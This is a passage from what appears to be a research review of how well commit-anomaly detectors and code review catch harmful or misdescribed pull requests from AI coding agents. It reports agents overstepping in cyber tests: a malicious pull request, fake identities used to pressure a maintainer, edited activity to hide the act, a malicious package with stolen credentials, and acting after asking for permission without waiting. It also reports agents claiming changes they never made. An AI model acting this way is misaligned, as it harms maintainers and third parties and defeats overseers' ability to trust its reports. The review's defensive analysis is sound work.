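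| Path traversal | A user reaches files outside the intended folder | 87 |
| Externally controlled format string | A user controls a template for the program's output | 69 |
| Cross-site scripting | Text from one user runs as code in another's browser | 60 |
| Hard-coded credentials | Anyone who can read the code can read a password or key | 48 |

A few pull requests account for many of these warnings, though Rabbi and colleagues describe the weaknesses as recurring. Only 15 of Copilot's rejected pull requests had any warnings, but those 15 contain 289 of the 306 warnings about regular expressions, 92 of the 110 about command injection and 40 of the 48 about credentials. Path traversal is a better example of a recurring weakness because it was the most common warning in the merged pull requests of three agents, which contain at least 57 of the 87 cases.

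Reviewers do not seem to have filtered out the flagged changes. The paper's percentages for each agent imply that 51 of the 354 merged pull requests had a warning (14%), compared with 29 of the 219 rejected ones (13%). Reviewers may have missed the problems, or judged them harmless, since Semgrep raises false alarms and Rabbi and colleagues did not confirm that an attacker could exploit the flagged code. The researchers also did not scan security patches written by people, so we can't tell from the 15.4% whether agents do worse.

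### Descriptions that do not match the code

A reviewer usually reads the description of a pull request before the diff, and an agent writes both. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, checked 23,247 closed pull requests from the same subset for descriptions that misstate the change. They scored each description from 0 to 1 on three questions: whether its length suits the amount of changed code (scope), whether the kinds of file it mentions really changed (files), and whether its wording fits the type of task (task). The overall score is

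s = 0.3 × scope + 0.4 × files + 0.3 × task

and anything below 0.61 counts as a serious mismatch. A description that fails the file check completely can score at most 0.6, so that failure alone is enough for a flag. A description that fails only one of the other two checks can still score 0.7 and pass.

By this measure, 406 descriptions (1.7%) were seriously inconsistent with the code. The true share is probably higher, because in a sample of 600 pull requests that two people rated by hand, the score had a precision of 74% but found only 55% of the real mismatches. If both rates held for the whole set, the true number would be about 550 (2.4%). The result depends heavily on the method. A neural network that compared the meaning of texts flagged 60% of the pull requests, with a precision of only 8%.

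Gong and colleagues also sorted 432 partly or wholly inaccurate descriptions by type. Of these, 45% claimed changes that the agent had not made, 22% left out significant changes, and 19% consisted of placeholder or boilerplate text. The omissions matter most for security, because a reviewer who trusts the description may not look for the missing changes.

Many of the other cases look like unfinished work. Copilot produced 234 of the 406 serious mismatches, and maintainers merged only eight of those. Its most common fault was claiming changes that did not exist. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it" and for an empty diff, which can't break anything but wastes the reviewer's time.

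Copilot also accounts for much of the difference in acceptance rates. Maintainers accepted 28% of the mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. When Copilot's pull requests are excluded, the rates are about 62% and 82%.

Mismatched pull requests took a mean of 55.8 hours to merge, 3.5 times the 16.0 hours for those without a mismatch. Only 115 mismatched pull requests were merged, and a few slow ones raise the mean. The paper's breakdown by agent covers 112 of the 115, which averaged about 34 hours, so the remaining three must have averaged more than a month. In the same breakdown, pull requests without a mismatch averaged about 13 hours, which lowers the ratio to 2.7. Among individual agents, the delay was statistically significant only for Codex, but it persisted overall after Gong and colleagues controlled for agent, task type and change size.

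### Predicting which pull requests maintainers reject

Siddiq and colleagues asked whether a project could tell from the start which security-related pull requests would fail. They searched the same 33,596 pull requests as Rabbi and colleagues with a different list of terms and checked the matches by hand. They found 1,293 that were security-related, nearly twice as many as Rabbi and colleagues had. Maintainers had closed 1,130 of these, including 435 (38.5%) that they rejected by closing them without merging.

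The predictors could use only what is known when a pull request opens, mainly its title, its description and the agent's identity. In a logistic regression, a longer title was the strongest sign of rejection, but the difference was small. Titles averaged 59.8 characters for rejected pull requests and 52.7 for merged ones. In a second analysis, the length of the description was the strongest sign. Security terms in the title, such as "password" or "token", made almost no difference.

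Siddiq and colleagues trained their models on 70% of the closed pull requests and tested them on the other 339. The first row of the table is a calculation for comparison.

| Method | Precision | Rejected pull requests found | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 38% | 100% | 0.55 |
| Logistic regression on simple features | 46% | 48% | 0.47 |
| Random forest on simple features | 49% | 41% | 0.45 |
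| fastText, trained on the wording | 62% | 60% | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT, trained on the wording | 52% | 85% | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with no training examples | 45% | 18% | 0.26 |

DistilBERT, a small language model, had the best F1 score, but it also flagged about half of the pull requests that maintainers later merged. Both models that used simple features had lower F1 scores than flagging every pull request. The test was also easier than real use because the data was split randomly instead of by date.

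The length of a description may partly indicate which agent wrote it. For security-related pull requests, the median description is 42 words for Codex, 336 for Copilot and 421 for Claude Code. Maintainers merged 87% of Codex's security-related pull requests and 50% of Copilot's, so a model that learns to rate long descriptions as risky is to some extent learning to rate Copilot's pull requests as risky. The agents are also used differently. Copilot mostly works on issues that a maintainer assigns to it, whereas developers start Codex themselves and may accept its work almost at once.

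Rejection is only a proxy for risk, so a model that predicts it perfectly could still be poor at finding vulnerabilities. A maintainer may reject a safe change because someone else has already fixed the problem, or merge a dangerous one because nobody noticed the flaw. Rabbi and colleagues examined the 219 rejections in their sample and found no explanation for 39% of them. Another 12% were closed for inactivity, and only 10.5% had introduced bugs or broken existing features. Pull requests that included test code had about half the odds of being merged, although adding tests is unlikely to make a change more dangerous.

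### Size, speed and messages compared with human work

Siddiq and colleagues also collected pull requests that people had submitted to 198 of the repositories where agents had done security work.

| | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Security-related pull requests merged | 61.5% | 79.2% |
| Other pull requests merged | 77.3% | 83.5% |
| Median time to close, security-related | 3.9 hours | 7.0 hours |
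| Median time to close, other | 7 minutes | 4.4 hours |

Security-related pull requests had a lower merge rate than other pull requests, by 15.8 percentage points for agents and 4.3 for people. Siddiq and colleagues take this as a sign that reviewers are especially wary of agents on security matters. But most of the agents' gap disappears when they compare pull requests with descriptions of similar length. When descriptions had up to 69 words, maintainers merged security-related changes slightly more often than others. When descriptions were longer, they merged 53% of the security-related changes and 60% of the rest. The paper gives no such breakdown for people, and the agents' pull requests come from many more repositories than people's do.

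The seven-minute median comes mostly from Codex, whose ordinary pull requests closed in about a minute. The median was nearly eight hours for Devin and almost 13 hours for Copilot. One minute leaves little time for review, though a developer may have read the code before Codex opened the pull request.

Siddiq and colleagues compare security-related agent pull requests only with other agent pull requests, so their figures don't show whether agents make larger changes than people do. Security-related pull requests touched 30.3 files on average, and the others touched 15.4. The averages for changed lines were 5,301 and 1,556, but these need caution. Elsewhere the paper gives averages of 2,720 lines for rejected security-related pull requests and 1,873 for merged ones, and no mix of those two groups can average 5,301.

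Agents' commit messages appear to be more complete than people's. Rabbi and colleagues ran a classifier over 2,823 agent-written messages and found that 70% stated both what had changed and why, compared with about 56% in an earlier study they cite of human projects. This comparison is rough because the projects differ. The gap between agents was much wider, with 80% of Devin's messages stating both but only 31% of Codex's.

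Pull requests with complete commit messages were accepted less often (46%) than those with incomplete ones (58%), largely because Codex writes terse messages and has most of its work accepted. Each commit message is also counted separately, so a pull request with twenty commits weighs twenty times as much as one with a single commit.

### Harmful changes that nobody requested

The pull requests in AIDev came from ordinary programming. The clearest cases of agents doing harm without being asked to come from cybersecurity tests, in which researchers switch off some of a model's safeguards and tell it to attack a practice target. We therefore can't use the rate at which agents went out of bounds in these tests as a base rate for everyday pull requests.

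The case closest to commit detection happened in July 2026, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, seven models attempted challenges on simulated networks in 122 runs. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

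In the most serious case, an agent running on Mythos 5 submitted a pull request with malicious code to a real open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused. When someone challenged the pull request in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. AISI found the pull request only when staff investigated an alert about unusual data leaving its test system.

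AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several they could not, but set no explicit rules for using the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible within its limits. The prompt can't fully explain the behavior, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI has not established whether the agent treated the maintainer as a real person or as part of the exercise.

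AISI counted 10 runs that went out of bounds, nine of the 43 with Mythos 5 and one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The 10 runs are not independent, because most of the actions belonged to one line of activity, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. This reuse makes it hard to treat the counts as rates for the two models. AISI reports no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

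A few days earlier, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. In one incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI while pursuing a fictional target. According to the AI Incident Database's *Claude Mythos 5*, the package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One was a security company's scanner, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Like the Shai-Hulud worm, the agent published directly to a registry, so there was no pull request for a maintainer to reject.

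In this case, the model had internet access by mistake. Its prompt stated that it had none, but the test environment, which an outside company ran, was misconfigured. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that the models were running without cyber safeguards, as in AISI's test. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but that total includes every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did.

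Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that the three models involved behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified its targets as real and continued. Mythos 5 noted that it was on the live internet, but then reasoned again that everything was simulated. The newest, a research prototype, stopped after concluding that the target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

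A newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, behaved similarly in simulations, attempting supply-chain attacks against open-source maintainers and creating fake identities. It sometimes asked for permission, then went ahead without a human's approval. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* summarises these results, which come from independent evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). Socket sells supply-chain security tools.

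OpenAI's own tests were more favourable. In realistic browsing and office tasks, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take unauthorised or destructive actions. Both results can be true, because a model can behave better than its predecessor in office tasks and still attempt an attack in another setting. A coding agent's usual work is closer to the office tasks, but OpenAI cautions in a revision to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

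## Which signals still work when the author is an agent

No published study appears to have run a commit-anomaly detector on agent-written patches labelled as harmful. Two studies come close. *How Safe Are AI-Generated Patches?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) used measurements from earlier detectors, including Anomalicious, to compare vulnerable agent patches with agent patches in general. The flaws were accidental, so the study covers risky patches rather than malicious ones. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how agent commits differ from human ones, but not whether the commits were harmful. Most of the rest of this section is inferred from how each signal works.

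| Signal | Assumption about people | Does it hold for an agent? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of day | They keep regular hours | Partly, while people start the agent's tasks | Measured for ordinary commits |
| Account age and trust | A good record takes time to build | No | Inference from the rules |
| File ownership and first-time edits | They know the files they have edited | Barely | Inference from the rules |
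| Change size | Each has a usual size | Partly, with a baseline of its own | Measured, with conflicting results |
| Sensitive files | None, since the file itself is the risk | Yes for planted code, but not for most accidental flaws | Measured for both, though the planted code came from human accounts |
| Message style | Each writes in their own way | Only as a sign of the product | Measured for authorship |
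| Agreement between message and code | They know what they changed | Partly, because agents also misdescribe unfinished work | Measured for mismatches, not harm |
| Review history | Reviewers read the code, and past acceptance predicts quality | Weakly | Acceptance measured, link to harm inferred |

### Time, trust and ownership

Commits at odd hours are suspicious because people are usually asleep then. Agents can work at any hour, but a person often starts them, so their commits still roughly follow the working day. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) reports that 37.2% of commits with AI-involved code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) reports that off-hours activity at one company rose from 7% to 11% of events after developers adopted AI. It counted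 an event as off-hours if it occurred more than five hours from the developer's usual weekday hour in 2024. A rule that flags off-hours events would therefore raise over 50% more flags for the same number of events.

An agent that works around the clock would make commit time useless as a signal. The scoring by Goyal and colleagues would give every hour the neutral score of 0.5. If the agent used a developer's account, an intruder who committed at 3:00 under the same name would no longer stand out.

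Account age and trust work less well as signals. A person needs months to build a long record of accepted work, but an agent that commits under a developer's account starts with that developer's record. An agent with its own account builds a record quickly. If it makes the same number of commits each day, it stops breaking Gonzalez and colleagues' rule on same-day commits by the third day and their rule on recent arrivals after a week. Copilot's commits all come from one account, whoever assigned the work, so the age of that account is no evidence about the person giving instructions.

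Evidence conflicts on whether agent authorship is itself a warning sign. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) looks at which commit came immediately before a human bug fix in the same file. Claude Code wrote that commit only 0.33 times as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. The ratio was 0.38 for the coding agent OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider, another agent. These ratios probably understate the agents' risk, because the earlier commit dates from a time when agents wrote a smaller share of the code. The comparison also doesn't check which lines caused the bug. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found AI-involved code slightly more likely to need follow-up fixes.

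Ownership rules are based on the assumption that people learn the files they work on. An agent may start each task with no memory of the last one, so editing a file once doesn't make it familiar with that file later. Gonzalez and colleagues identify contributors by name and email address, so the outcome depends on the account. A new bot account would break the first-time and ownership rules almost everywhere it worked. Once it had made most of the commits to most of the files, it would count as their owner and stop breaking those rules, even if its patches were no better.

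### Size and file types

Most studies find that agents make larger changes than people. In the 1,226 repositories that Horikawa and colleagues examined, the median commit changed 60 lines for Claude Code, 26 for Copilot and 21 for people. *Agentic Much?* (2026) reports that the largest commits were almost twice as frequent among AI-assisted commits as among human ones. If a project based its size limit on past human commits, it would therefore flag agent commits about twice as often as human ones, even if they were equally safe.

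However, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* found that commits with AI-involved code were smaller and touched fewer files. That category probably includes snippets that a developer pasted in or accepted from an assistant, whereas an agent usually carries out a whole task.

Sajadi and colleagues offer the most direct evidence on whether the size of a change indicates harm. They used SWE-bench, a collection of real issues from Python projects and the developers' fixes. They had two language models write patches and took published patches from four agents. Three code scanners checked each changed file before and after the patch. If at least two scanners reported new weaknesses in a file, a researcher checked the findings by hand.

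| System | Patches with confirmed vulnerabilities | Average files changed in those patches | Average files changed in all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 131 | 1.72 | 1.25 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 2.00 | 0.98 |
| OpenHands | 11 | 344.27 | 11.38 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 1.33 | 1.07 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 5.75 | 3.02 |

Llama wrote patches for 21,294 issues and the others for 2,294. In all six systems, the vulnerable patches touched more files on average, but only Llama's results rest on many cases. For Llama, the paper gives a Cliff's delta of 0.20. This is the chance that a random vulnerable patch touches more files than a random patch from the whole set, minus the chance that it touches fewer. It converts to an AUC:

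AUC = (1 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.60

A detector that used only the number of files would do slightly better than chance on Llama's patches. For OpenHands, the delta of 0.77 gives an AUC of almost 0.89. But three issues account for 35 of OpenHands's 44 vulnerabilities, and its patch for one of those issues was more than 500,000 lines long, which a reviewer would notice without a detector.

The labelling may also explain some of the link. Sajadi and colleagues acknowledge that heavily modified files give the scanners more chances to agree on a warning, and the same is probably true of patches with many files. The number of lines was a less consistent signal. Llama's vulnerable patches had fewer lines than average (1,740 compared with 2,218), but these figures probably reflect file length, because the model had to write out each file in full.

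Edits to sensitive files are the signal most likely to still work for agents, because a build script controls the same things whoever edits it. Horikawa and colleagues also found that the mix of file types in a commit hardly differs between agents and people in the same repository. A rule based on file types should therefore raise false alarms about equally often for both.

All eight malicious commits that Anomalicious detected touched sensitive files. But judging by the published averages, the 154 vulnerable patches in the table changed only one sensitive file in total, so a rule that flags changes to these files would have caught at most one of them. SWE-bench tasks mostly involve repairing Python code, and there is no reason to expect an accidental flaw in such a repair to be in a configuration file. The rule could plausibly still catch planted code, but nobody has tested it on malicious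 agent patches.

The lists of sensitive files also need updating. Projects now add files such as `AGENTS.md` and `CLAUDE.md`, which contain instructions for coding agents. An attacker who changed one could influence many later commits. With the settings that Gonzalez and colleagues published, Anomalicious would not treat `.md` files as sensitive, and its ownership rules exclude them.

### Messages and review

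Agents differ from people most clearly in how they write commit messages. In the typical repository Horikawa and colleagues compared, the median message was 73 words long for Claude Code and 10 for people. They removed all explicit credits to agents, then trained detectors to tell agents' commits from people's. The best detector reached an AUC of 0.859, but agents had written only 5.9% of all the commits and just 33% of those it flagged. A detector that used only the changed code had an AUC of 0.716.

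When an agent writes commit messages, they follow the agent's style rather than the user's. Ravich and Fire's method could detect an intruder who wrote differently from the account's owner, but if both used the same agent, their messages would probably look alike. Message style might still expose a crude forgery, such as a three-word commit message attributed to Claude, but an attacker could avoid that by having an agent write the message.

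A mismatch between the commit message and the code is worth checking whoever the author is. It suggests carelessness or concealment when the author is a person, but Gong and colleagues found that agents' mismatches often come from unfinished work, so they are weaker evidence of bad intent. A match is also weak evidence that the change is safe, because an agent can accurately describe a dangerous change without recognising the danger. When a SWE-bench task called for stronger password hashing, Llama added a password check based on MD5, an outdated method that makes passwords easy to guess. A message announcing new password hashing would have matched this code.

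Relying on review history means assuming that reviewers read the earlier work. Siddiq and colleagues cite a comparison by Watanabe and colleagues in which maintainers accepted 83.8% of Claude Code's pull requests and 91.0% of people's. Similar shares of the accepted ones were merged without revision (54.9% and 58.5%). But a product's acceptance rate combines easy and hard tasks, careful and careless users, and several model versions. Reviewers may also have less time for each change. At the company with the rise in off-hours work, the average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21 to 43.

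### Which past behaviour to compare with

Most of these signals need a baseline, and there are at least four candidates: the human whose account the agent uses, the agent product, the model version and the assigned task.

The human's history is the easiest to obtain and probably the worst choice. Suppose that a developer always writes 10-word messages and the agent always writes 73-word ones. If the agent has written a share p of the commits under that name, the mean is 10 + 63p words and the standard deviation is 63 × √(p(1 − p)). The agent's messages then lie this many standard deviations above the mean:

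63 × (1 − p) / (63 × √(p(1 − p))) = √((1 − p) / p)

| Agent's share of the history | Standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 |
| 5% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 20% | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.0 |

At first the detector flags every agent commit. Once the agent has written more than a fifth of the history, a two-standard-deviation limit on message length no longer flags any of its commits. The baseline now mixes both authors' commits and describes neither author well, so it is also less useful for spotting an intruder.

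A baseline for the product avoids this mixture and has plenty of data, but it requires knowing which commits the product made. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) lists configuration files as traces of an agent, but these files show only that a project has prepared for an agent, not which commits the agent wrote. Credits in commit messages are optional. According to Horikawa and colleagues, Claude Code lets users replace its credit with any text, and Microsoft changed the default for crediting Copilot in three consecutive releases of its code editor.

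Changes to a product can also shift an agent's baseline, even if the model stays the same. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector on commits from June 2025 and left it unchanged. Its AUC for recognising Copilot's commits fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 in August. One possible reason is a template in the product's workflow. The share of Copilot messages containing the line "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February 2026 to 8.8% in April before recovering.

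A new model can further change an agent's behaviour, such as how much it edits, which files it opens or how it explains its work. The study doesn't separate model versions, so its closest evidence on this effect comes from tests on unfamiliar agents. When the detector was trained without Claude Code's commits, a threshold chosen on the other agents caught only 0.5% of them. These tests measure whether a detector can identify an author, but anomaly detectors use many of the same measurements and would probably be unstable too.

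Giving each model version its own baseline would handle updates better, provided that the platform records the version, which the usual traces may omit. The baseline would start empty at each release, but at 2,000 commits a day, the 20 commits that Goyal and colleagues' tool requires would arrive in about 15 minutes. The bigger problem is that if a version has a fault from the start, the detector would learn the fault as normal from the version's first commits.

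Human behaviour is changing too, so a baseline built from old human commits goes out of date. Horikawa and colleagues compared commits people made before mid-2021 with commits people made since June 2025. The later commits had longer messages and changed more lines per file, though some of them may contain undisclosed AI work.

The assigned task is the most informative thing to compare a change against, because it limits what the change should contain. If someone asks an agent to correct a sentence in the manual, a change to the release script is strange even if the agent edits that script every day. The comparison also still works after a model update, because the request is the same. But requests often don't make the right scope clear. Of the 101 bug reports that led to vulnerable Llama patches, only 40 stated what the software was supposed to do.

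It probably makes sense for a single organisation to compare a commit's scope with the assigned task, its style and size with other commits from the same model version, and the files it changes with a fixed list of sensitive files. This design is inferred from the weaknesses above and is untested.

### When many copies share a fault

Thousands of copies of one model can share a tendency to make the same error, whereas one programmer's bad habit usually stays in that programmer's work. Command injection accounted for 79 of Llama's 135 confirmed vulnerabilities, and all four agents produced at least one case of it. These cases show that the same type of error can recur across patches, but they don't prove a common cause because they came from different tasks.

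The formula for message length also applies to a fault that is either present or absent. If a dangerous construction appears in 1% of the baseline's commits, each new case lies 9.9 standard deviations above the mean. At 20%, it lies exactly two above, and at higher rates the two-standard-deviation rule no longer flags it. If every baseline commit contains the construction, the standard deviation is zero. A model update that introduces a fault everywhere could trigger many alarms at first and then none, as the detector adds the faulty commits to its baseline.

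Shared faults also make a detection rate less reassuring. Ganz and colleagues' detector found 79% of backdoors. If ten harmful commits were unrelated, a detector with that rate would miss all ten only about once in six million times. If the ten were copies of one fault with the same measured features, it would probably catch all or none, and the chance of missing all ten would be about 21%.

A partial remedy is to compare against commits that the faulty model did not produce, such as older human commits or those from a different agent product. This comparison also flags harmless differences in style, so it works better for measurements of code and files than for message length.

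Repeated mistakes help defenders too, although a reviewer still has to notice the first case. After that, a search can find the other copies, and one decision can settle hundreds of similar flags. Copies of the same mistake in many repositories would also give researchers the labelled examples they lack.

### Records that human commits lack

Besides the commit, a coding agent can leave a record of the task it received, the files it read, the commands it ran and the results of its tests. Projects rarely have a complete log of the same steps for human programmers.

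A log of the agent's actions could show a reviewer what the diff leaves out, such as that the agent read a password file unrelated to its task or deleted a test after it failed. It could also help explain an odd diff. Of OpenHands' 195 possible vulnerabilities, 35 were in scripts written to reproduce a bug, and 75 were in packages or tool files that it had left in the repository. A reviewer could use the log to trace these files to a test run or an installation and remove them before judging the fix.

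Nobody appears to have tested whether activity records help identify harmful patches. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) shows that researchers can connect saved chat histories to the commits of open-source projects, but it examines how people use coding assistants, not whether the assistants cause harm. Some of the histories are older than their GitHub repositories because developers had worked on their own machines before publishing. A reviewer would need to link each conversation to the right commits.

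A record is also less reliable if the submitter can edit it. Submitters can edit a chat history stored in the repository, just as they can edit a commit message. The agent in AISI's test, for example, edited its earlier activity when challenged. A log that the platform writes and that neither the agent nor its user can change would be more reliable.

Logs would raise false alarms as well. An agent may read an unexpected file while looking for the cause of a bug, or run a strange command because the usual one failed. Developers may also refuse to share conversations that contain private information. If the agent writes insecure code in the right file and all the tests pass, the log may look as ordinary as the commit.

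### An agent as an insider

An agent with standing permission to change a repository resembles the insiders that earlier detectors missed. Ganz and colleagues' results suggest one reason for those misses. When their model found the second PHP backdoor, the commit was only one standard deviation from normal, the minimum for a flag. The impersonated author was three standard deviations from normal and probably contributed to the flag, because the graph linked the author to the commit.

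An agent may submit thousands of safe patches and one harmful one from the same account. The author node would look much the same for all of them, so a detector would have to rely on the commit and its files. These may look ordinary too. In Llama's password check, for example, the flaw was in code that the task had asked for. The file would be expected and the change need not be large, so a detector would have to read the code to find the problem.

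When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size from the same repository, language and month, the AUC of their main detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to chance. They did not test harmful patches, but simple measurements that barely distinguish an agent's commits from human commits of similar size may also be poor at distinguishing the same agent's harmful commits from its safe ones.

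An agent that causes harm through a faulty instruction or a misunderstood task has no reason to hide it, unlike a human insider, who can spend years building trust for a single attack and deliberately imitate harmless work. The agent might leave obvious signs, such as a very large diff. Metadata signals are therefore more promising for detecting careless overreach than deliberate concealment. An organisation can also limit an agent's task and log its work more closely than most open-source projects could with a volunteer.

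### The daily review load

Suppose an organisation's agents make 2,000 commits a day and its detector has Ganz and colleagues' detection rate of 79%. The false-positive rate could be either of the published figures, 0.70% and 10.75%, or the recalculated 2.3%.

If 1 in 1,000 of the 2,000 daily commits is malicious, the detector flags an average of 1.6 of the two malicious commits. At a false positive rate of 2.3%, it also flags about 46 of the 1,998 harmless ones. Reviewers then have to read 47.5 commits a day, and precision, the share of flagged commits that are malicious, is about 3.3%. If only 1 commit in 10,000 is malicious, reviewers read almost as many commits, but precision falls to 0.34%.

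| False-positive rate | Malicious commits | Reviews per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70% | 1 in 1,000 | 15.6 | 10.1% |
| 0.70% | 1 in 10,000 | 14.2 | 1.1% |
| 2.3% | 1 in 1,000 | 47.5 | 3.3% |
| 2.3% | 1 in 10,000 | 46.2 | 0.34% |
| 10.75% | 1 in 1,000 | 216 | 0.73% |
| 10.75% | 1 in 10,000 | 215 | 0.07% |

At ten minutes each, 46 reviews take nearly eight hours, a full day's work for one person. At two hours each, as in Ganz and colleagues' cost example, they would take 11 or 12 people a full day. With the lower base rate, a malicious commit would reach the reviewers about once every six days, and they would still have to recognise it. The detector would miss one about every 24 days.

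The base rates are invented, and the detector's rates, both of which could be different for agents, come from repositories written mostly or entirely by people. If the large commits that a detector tends to flag are twice as common among agents, the 46 false alarms could become about 90. A change to a message template could cause many more in a single day. Grouping similar commits would reduce the amount to read, and comparing each change with its task might remove some false alarms, but no published test shows how much either would help.
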